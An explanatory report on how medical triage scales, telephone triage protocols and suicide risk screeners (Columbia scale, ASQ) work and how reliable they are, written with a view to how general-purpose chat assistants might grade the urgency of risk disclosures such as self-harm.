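# Designing risk triage taxonomies for general-purpose conversational assistants

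## What does triage mean, and why would a chat assistant need it?

Triage means sorting people by how soon they need help and what kind, usually before anyone has diagnosed them. The word comes from the French *trier*, to sort, and at first referred to farm produce, as Iserson and Moskop recount in *Triage in Medicine, Part I* (2007). Most historians credit the first formal battlefield system to Dominique-Jean Larrey, Napoleon's chief surgeon, whose rule was to treat the dangerously wounded first, "without regard to rank or distinction". Civilian hospitals adopted triage in the second half of the twentieth century. In a modern emergency department, a nurse typically spends two to five minutes with each new arrival and then assigns a category with a maximum waiting time. On the five-level Australasian Triage Scale, covered in the Australian Department of Health and Aged Care's *Emergency Triage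 Education Kit* (2024), these maximums range from no wait in category 1 to 120 minutes in category 5.

General-purpose chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now receive many of the same disclosures as a triage nurse, including suicidal thoughts, an urge to hurt someone, a night of heavy drinking, hearing voices and chest pain. These fall into five risk domains, or kinds of danger: self-harm, violence to others, intoxication, psychosis and medical illness. A risk signal is anything in a conversation that raises the probability of serious harm, whether the user states it or only implies it. Any reply to a risk signal amounts to a judgement about urgency, even if no developer planned it that way. For example, an assistant that simply continues helping with the user's essay is treating the risk as non-urgent.

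Iserson and Moskop reserve the term "triage" for situations that meet three conditions: resources are at least modestly scarce, a health worker assesses each patient individually, and the worker follows an established plan. *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, a systematic review, states that triage is unnecessary without a queue. An assistant can reply to a million people at once, so it isn't obvious that "triage" is the right word for what it does, but the crisis counsellors, human reviewers and ambulance crews it might send users to are limited. If it sent them every unhappy user, people in real danger would have to queue for help.

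Telephone triage is the closer model. Haimi and Wheeler (2024), in *Safety in Teletriage by Nurses and Physicians*, describe it as the remote assessment of worrying symptoms to estimate their urgency. It ends in a "disposition", an instruction about when and where the caller should get further care. For example, according to *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, nurses at Australia's healthdirect helpline can transfer a caller straight to the ambulance service, send them to an emergency department, tell them to see a doctor within a fixed period (from four hours to two weeks), or advise them to look after themselves at home. The output is a destination and a deadline. Choosing the destination is routing, and routing a case to someone with more power to act is escalation. An assistant could use coarser deadlines than healthdirect's, and four urgency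 levels would cover most of what it needs: emergency now, same day, within days, and no deadline.

Triage can err by giving a case a lower urgency level than it needs (under-triage) or a higher one (over-triage). In a hospital, under-triage endangers the patient, while over-triage endangers the other people waiting. With an assistant, over-triage can also harm the person it was meant to protect. *MindGuard* (Farinhas, Guerreiro et al., 2026) argues that needless escalation disrupts rapport and makes people less willing to disclose anything next time.

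### Topic, severity and urgency

Three kinds of list look alike on paper, and people often use one where they need another.

The first is a list of harmful topics, which developers use to moderate content. OpenAI's *Moderation*, a guide for developers, describes a free classifier with thirteen categories. Three of them concern self-harm: content that promotes or depicts it, content in which the speaker expresses an intent to do it, and content that gives instructions. For each category, the classifier returns a score between 0 and 1, which represents its confidence that the content is present. A score of 0.95 therefore indicates more confidence than a score of 0.60, but not a more urgent case. The intent category comes closest to triage, but it doesn't indicate when the person intends to act. OpenAI tells developers to treat the scores as signals for their own policy and not as automatic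 decisions.

A severity scale measures how bad a condition is. The PHQ-9, a common depression questionnaire, has nine items, each scored from 0 to 3 by how often a symptom troubled the person over the past two weeks. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* gives totals of 5, 10, 15 and 20 as the thresholds for mild, moderate, moderately severe and severe symptoms. These grades don't show how soon someone needs help. A person who has scored 21 for months may be in treatment and need nothing new tonight, while a person with a low total may still report thoughts of death or self-harm on the ninth item. *Suicidal ideation among mental health patients at hospital discharge* notes that this item may predict suicide even when the depression is less severe.

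A triage scale ranks cases by how soon someone must act. Emergency medicine deliberately separates this urgency from severity. The *Guidelines on the Implementation of the ATS in Emergency Departments* (2016), which cover the Australasian Triage Scale, state that urgency "is not synonymous with complexity or severity". Someone with an advanced chronic illness may be able to wait an hour, while someone who has just swallowed something poisonous may need immediate treatment even if they feel well.

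A message's topic alone can't determine how an assistant should respond, as two invented examples show. In one, a woman writes that her brother died last month, and that her grief has brought back memories of her own suicide attempt six years ago and of the friends who sat with her afterwards. In the other, a man writes that he has made up his mind and it will be tonight, once his flatmate has gone out.

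| | Topic list | Severity scale | Triage scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a result tells you | The subject is present | How bad the condition is | How soon to act, and how |
| The bereaved woman | Self-harm | Unknown without more questions | Probably no deadline, once she has answered a question or two |
| The man with a plan | Self-harm | Unknown without more questions | Emergency now |

The "probably" matters because the woman's history is a real risk signal. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), identifies past attempts and past self-injury as the most reliable indicators of future risk, so ignoring her history would also be a mistake. Her message shows no sign of present intent, and the sensible way to find out whether there is any is to ask her how she is now.

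Farinhas and colleagues, who work on a mental-health chatbot, report that general-purpose safety classifiers often treat a past episode, or a story about somebody else, as a current intention. They may also miss early or indirect signs, because a person can be in danger without mentioning self-harm. A question about how to rehome a much-loved dog by Friday could be such a sign, though most users who ask it are moving house.

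### Agreement and accuracy

Researchers test a triage scale separately for reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistently different raters, or one rater on different days, give the same case the same level. Validity is how closely the level matches the person's true need. Raters can agree perfectly and all be wrong, so reliability doesn't guarantee validity. But validity does require reliability, because if two nurses put the same patient in different categories, at least one of them is wrong.

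The percentage of cases on which raters agree is a badly misleading measure of reliability when events are rare. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 messages. Both call the same 10 urgent, each calls another 10 urgent that the other does not, and both pass the remaining 970. They agree on 980 messages, or 98%, but on only 10 of the 30 that at least one of them called urgent.

Now consider how much of that they would get by luck. Each rater calls 20 messages in 1,000 urgent, which is 2%. If they scattered those labels at random, both would say "urgent" on 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004 of the messages and both would say "pass" on 0.98 × 0.98 = 0.9604. Chance alone gives 96.08% agreement. Cohen's kappa takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the chance agreement $p_c$, and divides by the most that anyone could have gained over chance:

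$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_c}{1 - p_c} = \frac{0.98 - 0.9608}{1 - 0.9608} \approx 0.49$$

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance, so these raters are about halfway between. Of the 30 messages that at least one rater called urgent, both raters called only 10 urgent. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, recommend reporting agreement for each category separately. For "urgent", the formula gives 2 × 10 / (2 × 10 + 10 + 10), or 50%, so when one rater calls a message urgent, the other does too half the time.

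Kappa depends partly on how common each category is. Kowalska and colleagues took real ratings by two veterinary eye specialists, who agreed on 53 of 60 dogs' left eyes. Kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the ratings fell in one category. When they rearranged the data so that the two categories were about equally common, with the same 53 agreements and 7 disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. A low kappa on rare emergencies therefore doesn't prove that the raters were careless, and kappas from studies with very different mixes of cases are hard to compare.

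The same pattern appears in chatbot conversations. Farinhas and colleagues had ten psychologists play patients in conversations with a therapy model, and three others label 1,134 of the resulting messages as safe, as a self-harm risk or as a risk to others. The three were unanimous on 94.4% of messages, but Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that works for more than two raters, was only 0.57. Farinhas and colleagues call the agreement high and attribute the lower figure to the rarity of unsafe messages. That is partly right, but the psychologists split on roughly 60 messages, while the majority vote marked only about 42 as unsafe. Even licensed clinicians reading the same transcript seem to disagree a good deal about which messages are unsafe.

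Validity is harder to measure because it requires knowing the right answer. *Are 5-level triage systems improved by using a symptom based approach?*, a Danish study of emergency departments, notes that there is no established consensus on what true urgency is, so researchers mostly use stand-in indicators. Suicide and violence add another difficulty, because when an alarm brings help that prevents the harm, the correct call looks like a false alarm in the records.

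When a reference standard exists, a few simple proportions describe accuracy. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021) works through the example of a prostate cancer test on 2,162 men, 499 of whom had significant cancer on biopsy.

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags. It flagged 489 of the 499, or 98%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it leaves unflagged. It left 263 of 1,663 alone, or 16%.
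- Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who are true cases. The test flagged 1,889 men to find those 489, so the figure is 26%.

Moving the threshold trades the first two against each other. A stricter threshold on the same test raised specificity to 57% and cut sensitivity to 72%. No threshold eliminates both errors, so whoever sets it has to decide which error is worse.

The base rate, or how common the danger is in the group being sorted, matters as much as the test. A test's sensitivity and specificity stay roughly fixed when it moves to a new population, but its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that are correct, changes with the base rate. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care* gives an example in which one test's predictive value is 82% where half the people have the condition and 19% where one in twenty does. A psychiatric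 emergency clinic is something like the first population. A general chat assistant mostly handles homework and recipes, so its base rate is far lower than even the second population's.

### How an assistant's position differs from a nurse's

A hospital triage nurse starts assessing patients before they speak, from how they walk in and the colour of their skin. The nurse then notices whether they can finish a sentence, and measures their pulse, breathing rate, temperature and blood pressure. Over the telephone, a nurse can't see the patient or take any of these measurements, and over text they can't hear the patient's voice either.

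Rydell, Jakobsson and Stjernswärd (2025), in *Nurses’ experiences of text-based digital triage at primary healthcare centres in Sweden*, interviewed six nurses who had moved from the phone to written forms and chat. The nurses described losing their "clinical ear", the information in a caller's breathing, coughing, tone and mood. Patients also interpreted the words on a form differently. One nurse said that everybody with a blocked nose ticks "breathing difficulties". One patient's written account of stomach pain was so alarming that the patient was given a same-day emergency appointment, but the patient missed it and didn't reply until several days later. Six interviews are too few to show how often this happens, but they illustrate how written descriptions can mislead, and a chat assistant depends on written descriptions too. The nurses asked extra questions, and when those failed they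 phoned the patient or booked an appointment. A text-only assistant can ask questions, but it usually has no equivalent of the phone call or the appointment. If it accepts photographs, it can also look at a rash or wound, which the nurses found valuable.

An assistant also knows less than a triage nurse about who is writing. The healthdirect nurse records the caller's age, sex, postcode and relationship to the patient before giving advice. An assistant often has none of this, and users can misstate their age. Saltz and Leibowicz rank past attempts as the most predictive factor, but point out that most AI systems have no access to a person's record of them. Some assistants remember earlier conversations, but these include only what the user chose to mention, and the primer warns that memory can help maintain a delusion as well as track someone's progress.

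Telephone nurses often turn to a colleague when they are unsure, according to *The telephone nursing dialogue process*, a review of the field. Clinicians also work under a duty of care, with legal rules about when they must act. A chat assistant has no such duty and no staff to consult. As of February 2026, Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or directly to a human helper. The companies pointed users to outside services and left the next step to the users.

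The last disadvantage is that everyone at a triage desk is there because somebody thinks something is wrong, while most people open a chat assistant for other reasons. Any risk signal may therefore appear in the middle of a request for, say, a cover letter, from a person who hasn't asked for help and may not want any.

However, the assistant is available at any hour, including to people who will never see a nurse. By some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some avoid crisis lines because they fear the call will end in involuntary hospitalisation. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that chatbots encounter suicidal thoughts on a scale no clinician can match, partly because users return to them before, during and after a crisis. The assistant also doesn't have the nurse's five-minute limit, so it can ask follow-up questions and change the urgency level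 if the answers change. This matters because people move towards a crisis and back again, sometimes within one conversation.

One participant in the consultations behind the primer suggested comparing the assistant to a suicide prevention "gatekeeper", a more modest comparison than the nurse. Suicide prevention programmes train ordinary people as gatekeepers in a routine called QPR, for question, persuade and refer. The gatekeeper asks directly about suicidal thoughts and plans, persuades the person to accept help, and refers them to someone who can give it. Gatekeepers don't diagnose or treat anyone, but they do have to judge whether the person can wait for help.

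## How do hospitals and phone lines rank medical urgency, and how reliably?

Most research on hospital triage concerns four scales, each with five levels. The Emergency Severity Index dominates in the United States, and the Manchester Triage System is common in Britain and the rest of Europe. The other two are the Canadian and Australasian scales. Telephone services have adapted the same ideas for callers whom staff cannot see.

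### The four decisions of the Emergency Severity Index

Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel devised the Emergency Severity Index in 1998. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) reports that 94% of American emergency departments use it. The Index ranks patients from level 1 (most urgent) to level 5 (least urgent). The nurse makes up to four decisions in a fixed order, but needs only one or two for the sickest patients.

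The nurse first decides whether the patient needs immediate lifesaving treatment, such as help with breathing, a blood transfusion or a drug to reverse a severe allergic reaction. If so, the patient gets level 1. Only treatments count, so needing an urgent brain scan for a stroke doesn't alone put a stable patient in level 1. Level 1 patients often look desperately ill, and the nurse shouldn't delay their treatment to take a full set of vital signs (pulse, breathing rate and so on).

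For everyone else, the nurse asks whether the situation is high-risk. Patients get level 2 if they could easily get worse, if they are newly confused or drowsy, or if they are in severe pain or distress. Examples include chest pain that suggests a heart attack and a fever in someone on chemotherapy. A pain score of 7 out of 10 should make the nurse consider level 2, but the score alone isn't enough to assign it. Someone with a broken limb may report 10 out of 10 and still be able to wait with ice and painkillers, while someone with similar pain from a kidney stone should get level 2. This decision relies heavily on judgement, and the handbook cites research that found nurses make it correctly about 43% of the time.

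Level 2 also covers most of the non-medical risk domains. It includes patients who are suicidal, homicidal, psychotic or violent, and a suspected poisoning also counts as high-risk. The Index therefore puts a suicidal person ahead of someone with a sprained wrist, but it gives the nurse no way to rank one suicidal person against another.

If the patient is neither level 1 nor level 2, the nurse predicts how many types of resource the department will need before it can discharge or admit them. Two or more types mean level 3, one means level 4, and none means level 5. Several blood tests count as one resource because they are all laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. A healthy three-year-old with earache needs only an examination and a prescription, neither of which counts as a resource, so the child is level 5. A 22-year-old man with pain in the lower right of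 his abdomen will probably need blood tests, intravenous fluid and a scan, so he is level 3.

Finally, the nurse checks the vital signs of everyone at levels 3 to 5. In an adult, a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or a blood oxygen reading below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level. If the man with abdominal pain had a pulse of 125, the nurse might move him up to level 2.

The lower three levels thus measure expected workload more than urgency, and a count of X-rays is of little use to an assistant. An assistant could more easily borrow the order of the first two decisions, checking for an immediate threat to life, then for a risk of rapid deterioration, and only then for anything else. The Emergency Nurses Association also warns nurses not to lower a patient's level because the department is full. An assistant's developer could make the same mistake by rating cases as less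 urgent because there are too few counsellors or reviewers to take them.

### Scales that start from a complaint or a time limit

A nurse using the Manchester Triage System first chooses one of about 50 flowcharts to match the patient's presenting complaint. The charts cover headache and abdominal pain, as well as self-harm, overdose and poisoning, mental illness, "apparently drunk" and "behaving strangely". Each chart has a fixed series of questions, called discriminators, in descending order of urgency. The first questions are about threats to life, such as a blocked airway or failing breathing, and later ones are about problems such as moderate pain. The nurse works down the chart, and the first "yes" determines the patient's urgency level.

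A nurse using this method can err in choosing either the flowchart or the discriminator. *Reliability analysis of the Manchester Triage System* compared nurses' choices at both steps with a reference answer. It found substantial agreement on the flowchart, even among nurses with less than a year in emergency care, but nurses new to the profession did worse on the discriminator. Choosing a flowchart may be harder in a chat. A woman who writes that her head has been pounding since a fight with her husband could belong under headache, head injury or assault, and each flowchart would prompt different questions.

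The Canadian Triage and Acuity Scale lists presenting signs and symptoms, with a level for each. The Australasian Triage Scale defines its categories by the state of the airway, breathing, circulation and consciousness. Both scales and the Manchester system set a maximum waiting time for each level. The Index sets none, although some published comparisons list waiting times for it. The times below come from *Performance of triage systems in emergency care* (Zachariasse, van der Hagen and colleagues, 2019), except those for the Australasian scale, which come from *The Australasian Triage Scale Level 5 Criteria may need to be revised* (Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi, 2017).

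| Scale | Where the nurse starts | Maximum wait in minutes, levels 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index | Need for lifesaving treatment | None set |
| Manchester | Presenting complaint | 0, 10, 60, 120, 240 |
| Canadian | Presenting signs and symptoms | 0, 15, 30, 60, 120 |
| Australasian | Airway, breathing, circulation, consciousness | 0, 10, 30, 60, 120 |

A patient at level 3 may wait twice as long under the Manchester system as under the Canadian or Australasian scale. Knowing how many levels a scale has is therefore of little use without a deadline or an action for each level.

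### How far nurses agree

*Reliability of the emergency severity index* (Mirhaghi, Haydari and colleagues, 2015) pooled 19 studies of the Index from six countries and found an agreement coefficient of 0.791. That figure depends a good deal on how researchers count disagreements, though it sounds high for a judgement that takes a few minutes.

Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement alike. On a five-level scale that seems harsh, since confusing levels 1 and 5 is worse than confusing levels 4 and 5, so many triage studies use a weighted kappa:

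$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the share of cases that one rater put at level $i$ and the other at level $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that disagreement. If the penalty is 1 for any disagreement, the result is ordinary kappa. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between the levels, so on a five-level scale a one-level disagreement gets a quarter of the largest possible penalty. Quadratic weights make the penalty proportional to the square of the distance, which reduces that fraction to a sixteenth.

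In *Evaluating implementation of the Emergency Severity Index in a Belgian hospital*, nurses rated written cases after training, and 77.5% of their answers matched the manual. Kappa was 0.72 unweighted, 0.84 with linear weights and 0.92 with quadratic weights. The choice of weights therefore makes the same ratings, more than a fifth of them wrong, look either decent or nearly perfect. Mirhaghi (2015), in *Comment on Alquraini et al*, objects that weighted kappa penalizes one-level disagreements far too lightly. The objection seems right for triage, because the line between levels 2 and 3 separates patients who need a bed now from patients who can sit in the waiting room.

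It also explains some of the field's most favorable results. In *Assessment of inter-observer reliability of two five-level triage and acuity scales*, ten Canadian nurses, randomly assigned to training in one of two scales, rated 200 cases. Agreement, calculated with quadratic weights, was 0.91 on the Canadian scale and 0.89 on the Index. In *A Method for Reviewing the Accuracy and Reliability of a Five-Level Triage*, Howlett and Atkinson (2012) had a trained nurse re-triage two months of real visits from the charts. Kappa was about 0.60, and 14% to 16% of the original levels were inconsistent with the Canadian scale's criteria.

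The Australasian scale has the weakest record. Mirhaghi and Ebrahimi cite a pooled coefficient of 0.390 and point out that its two least urgent categories share the same physiological criteria, so nurses have little basis for telling them apart. An older Australian study, included in *Emergency Department Triage Scales and Their Components*, fits that explanation. When 31 nurses rated ten written cases, agreement was 79% for category 3 but only 39% for category 5. However, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Comparison of Reliability and Validity of the Chinese Four-Level and Three-District Triage*, obtained a weighted kappa of 0.731 with the Australasian scale when nurses assessed 254 patients on site in a Chinese hospital. The nurses' training and the mix of patients may affect reliability as much as the scale's wording does.

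Agreement depends somewhat on who the raters are. Mirhaghi and colleagues found higher agreement among experts than among other groups. In *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020) pooled 13 studies of children's triage and found a weighted kappa of 0.747 between pairs of nurses, but 0.659 between nurses and experts. Nurses may agree more with each other because those in the same department learn the same habits, including wrong ones.

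Raters agree only slightly more about written cases than about live patients, even though everyone rating a written case reads the same words. Ebrahimi and colleagues report agreement of 0.740 for written cases and 0.709 for live patients, with overlapping margins of error. They also cite an earlier comparison in which agreement was higher for live patients, at 0.9 against 0.76. They attribute this to clinical clues that a live patient gives and a written description leaves out. If so, text removes some of the information that helps nurses agree.

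Written cases let researchers check answers against a key. In *Nurses’ accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) gave 30 standard teaching cases to triage nurses at four Swiss hospitals. The nurses chose the right level about 60% of the time, under-triaged 27% of the cases and over-triaged 14%. This accuracy is far lower than one might expect from the pooled kappas.

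### What counts as the right answer?

Real patients, unlike teaching cases, don't come with an official answer for how urgent they are. Urgency is a claim about what would happen if the patient had to wait, and hospitals try to prevent that. Researchers therefore infer urgency from what happened afterwards. Among the 66 studies that Zachariasse and colleagues reviewed, 47 used hospital admission as a proxy for urgency, 13 used intensive care admission and 12 used death in the emergency department. Others used length of stay, number of resources, cost or expert opinion.

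Each of these standards can misjudge triage decisions in predictable ways. A person with a severe allergic reaction may need an injection within minutes and go home the same day. The Emergency Nurses Association lists this, low blood sugar, alcohol intoxication and overdose as conditions that can be level 1 emergencies and still end in discharge. A study that uses admission as its standard would count a correct level 1 for these patients as over-triage. Using death as the standard can also cause the opposite error, because a person in the last stage of a long illness may die soon after arrival although no faster treatment would have helped. Death is also so rare that small studies contain hardly any cases. It occurred in an average of 0.2% of adults in the studies that Zachariasse and colleagues could compare.

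Admission also depends on local habits and on how many beds are free. Expert opinion avoids that problem, but it replaces the outcome with another judgement of the same kind. None of these measures works particularly well for suicidal patients, since someone in grave danger may never need intensive care if staff keep them safe for the night.

With those limits in mind, the established scales do moderately well. Zachariasse and colleagues found 33 triage systems, but 25 had only one published evaluation, so they compared only the Index, the Manchester system and the Canadian scale. They counted levels 1 and 2 as high urgency. Across studies, nurses had placed 58% to 88% of the adults who went on to intensive care in those levels. For children, the range was 71% to 93%. Nurses had correctly given a lower level to 64% to 98% of the adults who later went home. No scale was clearly better than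 the others, and results for the same scale varied widely between hospitals.

*Diagnostic test accuracy of the Emergency Severity Index* (Wandl, Kellerer and colleagues, 2025) covers 27 studies and about 511,000 patients. The Index's sensitivity was about 82% for both early death and intensive care, while its specificity was 71% for death and 82% for intensive care. Roughly one in five critically ill patients was therefore assigned a level meant for people who could wait. Most of the studies came from single university hospitals, and ordinary departments may do worse.

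### A third of patients at the wrong level

In the largest study, *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million adult visits between 2016 and 2020 to 21 community emergency departments run by Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health system. Five emergency physicians and three nurses agreed on which treatments indicate critical illness, then wrote rules for a program to compare each patient's triage level with the treatments and resources that followed, rather than with admission or death. For instance, a patient at level 3 who needed a critical treatment counted as under-triaged. When pairs of clinicians reviewed 200 records without seeing the program's classifications, their classifications matched the program's 96% of the time.

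By this standard, nurses put 32.2% of patients at the wrong level, over-triaging 28.9% and under-triaging 3.3%. Among patients who needed a critical treatment, only 65.9% had been placed in level 1 or 2, so nurses had missed about a third of the patients for whom triage matters most. Few patients are critically ill, so the overall under-triage rate would be low almost regardless of how well nurses identified emergencies. This effect is much stronger for a chat assistant, so a developer who reported only the share of all conversations it under-triaged would provide very little information about how well it identifies emergencies.

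Sax and colleagues classed only about a third of the under-triage and a quarter of the over-triage as meaningful, or roughly 1% and 7% of all visits. Their rules can also misclassify mental health patients. They counted a level 2 patient as over-triaged if the visit used fewer than two types of resource, and they left out specialist consultations because the records didn't capture them consistently. A suicidal patient who saw a psychiatrist and needed one blood test would thus count as over-triaged, although the handbook requires level 2. The study also tested version 4 of the Index, and version 5 gives more detailed guidance on levels 1 and 2.

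After adjustment for other factors, Black patients were 18.5% more likely than white patients to be under-triaged, and the under-triage rate at the worst hospital was three times that at the best. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that patients with a history of mental illness or substance use are especially exposed to stigma at triage. Many of the people whose messages an assistant would have to sort have such a history, and a model trained on past triage decisions could learn the same stigma.

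### Triage by telephone

A telephone nurse can ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, and whether anything suggests a high risk, but cannot do the final check of vital signs. The Emergency Nurses Association's handbook describes an alert elderly patient who complains only of dizziness but has a pulse of 32, or of 180. Either reading would move the patient to level 1 at a triage desk, but a telephone nurse would hear only about the dizziness. The handbook also cites an Iranian study of 551 patients whom nurses moved up from level 3 to level 2, nearly all of whom had a fast pulse or fast breathing.

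Telephone services make up for some of this with red-flag questions. A red flag is a symptom or circumstance that makes a dangerous cause likely enough to justify urgent care, even though most people with the complaint don't have that cause. With a headache, for example, the nurse needs to know whether it came on suddenly and severely, which can indicate bleeding around the brain. Fever, a stiff neck, vomiting, confusion or trouble speaking also affect how urgent the call is. Callers may not mention these unless asked, because they don't know which details matter.

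Some red-flag questions replace observations that a nurse can't make over the phone. A nurse at a hospital desk can see that someone is struggling to breathe, while a nurse on the phone can listen to the person's breathing or ask whether they can finish a sentence. Unfinished sentences are not a reliable sign in text, because people often type in fragments when nothing is wrong.

Two widely used phone triage systems ask about the most urgent problems first. In England, the NHS 111 helpline uses NHS Pathways, a program that allows call handlers without clinical training to triage callers. They first ask questions that would reveal an immediate threat to life, and send an ambulance if they find one. Otherwise they ask about the particular symptom until the program reaches a disposition, and they can pass difficult calls to a clinician. Many American nurses use the Schmitt-Thompson protocols,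 a large set of guides organised by complaint. Each guide lists its questions from most to least urgent, and the first "yes" determines the disposition, much as in a Manchester flowchart. Nurses can still apply clinical judgement when the disposition doesn't seem to fit the caller.

Any system that sends people to urgent care after a single "yes" will tend towards over-triage. Suppose a protocol has ten red-flag questions, and 3% of callers with a harmless problem answer "yes" to each of them, independently of the others. The share who answer "no" to all ten is $0.97^{10} \approx 0.74$, so the protocol sends 26% of the harmless callers to urgent care. Every extra question catches a few more emergencies but also raises that percentage. Real answers aren't independent, which reduces the effect, but vague wording makes it worse. The Swedish nurses in the previous section had this problem when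 patients ticked "breathing difficulties" for a blocked nose.

Telephone nurses' agreement with experts can vary greatly between kinds of call. *A new Bayesian method for the estimation of emergency nurses' thresholds* compared nurses' and experts' decisions on whether each of 15 telephone scenarios reached the threshold for an emergency response. In one scenario that the experts considered mild, 71% of the nurses agreed. Agreement was very high for four scenarios and very low for another. A service that wanted to improve would learn more from the scenario its nurses got wrong than from the overall average.

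Online symptom checkers, which predate today's chat assistants, work without a nurse. The user enters symptoms and answers a series of questions, and the program suggests possible causes, where to seek care, or both. If the user misreads a question, nobody is there to notice that the answer doesn't fit the rest of their account, so the mistake can change the advice.

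## Can suicide risk be sorted into levels?

The Emergency Severity Index groups suicidal patients together at level 2. To rank them, many hospitals use the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, an interview that sorts suicidal thoughts and behaviour into ordered categories. In 2012 the US Food and Drug Administration endorsed the scale's categories as the standard for other suicide scales in drug trials, according to *Direct Comparison of the Psychometric Properties of Multiple Interview and Patient-Rated Assessments* (Youngstrom, Hameed and colleagues, 2015).

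### From a wish to be dead to a plan

The full interview also covers how often the thoughts come, how long they last and what holds the person back. The screening version has only six questions. The first five are about the past month:

1. Wish to be dead: has the person wished to be dead, or to fall asleep and not wake up?
2. Active thoughts: have they thought about killing themselves?
3. Thoughts of how: have they considered how they might do it?
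4. Intent: have they had some intention of acting on the thoughts?
5. Plan: have they started to work out the details, and do they intend to go through with it?
6. Behaviour: have they ever done, started or prepared anything to end their life, and was it in the past three months?

On the Columbia suicide risk screen, anyone who answers "no" to question 2 skips to question 6. Columbia University's *SAFE-T Protocol with C-SSRS (Columbia Risk and Protective Factors) Lifetime/Recent* (2026), a form for young people, converts the answers into three risk levels. Columbia University's *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen with Triage Points for Emergency Department* (2026) attaches an action to each answer instead.

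| Most serious "yes" | Level on the youth form | Action on the emergency form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2: wish to be dead, active thoughts | Low | Mental health referral at discharge |
| 3: thoughts of how | Moderate | Mental health referral at discharge |
| 4 or 5: intent, plan | High | Notify a clinician immediately and take safety precautions |
| 6: behaviour over three months ago | Moderate | Mental health referral at discharge |
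| 6: behaviour within three months | High | Notify a clinician immediately and take safety precautions |

A hypothetical student has thought about suicide this month and considered how, but says she would never do it. She also attempted suicide two years ago. Her answers put her at moderate risk. If she adds that she wrote goodbye letters last week, that counts as preparation and moves her to high risk, even though she still denies that she intends to act.

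The emergency form has three levels but only two actions, because moderate and low answers lead to the same referral. Columbia University makes the same division on its general triage page, where it calls recent intent and recent behaviour the "most worrisome answers" and leaves the next steps to each setting.

### A shorter screener that asks about right now

The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) come from the US National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH). The current form, NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool*, starts with four questions. They cover a recent wish to be dead, a feeling that the patient or their family would be better off if the patient were dead, thoughts of suicide in the past week, and any past attempt. If the patient answers "yes" to any of these, staff ask a fifth question, whether the patient is having thoughts of killing themselves right now. If so, the result is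 an "acute positive", and staff keep the patient in sight until an urgent mental health evaluation is done. If not, the patient gets a brief safety assessment to see whether they need the full evaluation.

The two screeners can rank the same people in opposite orders. Suppose one man plans to kill himself next weekend and intends to do it, but isn't thinking about it during screening. He is high risk on the Columbia screener and a non-acute positive on the ASQ. A second man has a passing thought of suicide during screening, with no method or intent. He is low risk on the Columbia screener but an acute positive on the ASQ, which means staff can't let him leave. Both tools are meant to detect present danger, but the Columbia screener bases it on intent and the ASQ on thoughts at that moment. An assistant that used only the ASQ's fifth question, which covers current thoughts, would probably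 miss some people with plans.

The action a category requires can also change while its name stays the same. Under NIMH's *Suicide Risk Screening Tool* (2020), a patient with a non-acute positive result could not leave before being evaluated. Under the 2025 form, an adult with that result who refuses the brief assessment may go home if staff have no other safety concerns.

The original validation study, *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)*, tested 17 candidate questions in children's emergency departments and kept the best four, which had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6%. These figures measure how well the four questions matched the results of a longer questionnaire about suicidal thoughts, not how well they predict later suicide attempts. ACLP's *ASQ Toolkit “Can Play a Key Role” in Suicide Prevention* does cite some evidence about later risk, a 2019 study in which young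 people who screened positive were more likely to return with suicidal thoughts or behaviour within three months.

### Do raters agree?

Trained interviewers agree fairly well on Columbia ratings. Nam, Um and colleagues pooled reliability figures from 35 studies and report that agreement between raters, mostly measured by kappa, ranged from 0.67 to 1.00.

Youngstrom and colleagues examined finer categories by giving 199 psychiatric inpatients the Columbia interview and two versions of the Sheehan scale on the same day, with the same interviewer. Three trained judges then re-rated 89 of the interviews from video. Kappa ranged from 0.52 to 1.00 for broad categories and from 0.48 to 1.00 for finer ones. The Columbia and Sheehan interviews also put significantly different numbers of patients in many of the finer categories, so a patient's category depends partly on which interview is used. Because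 the judges all watched the same recorded answers, the study couldn't test whether patients would have given a different interviewer the same answers.

No test can establish for certain whether someone has had suicidal thoughts, so Youngstrom and colleagues statistically estimated each patient's true status from all the interviews together. By that standard, the Columbia interview detected 95% of the patients who had suicidal thoughts in the past month. But because 90% of these inpatients had such thoughts, about a third of the patients whose interview result was negative had them too.

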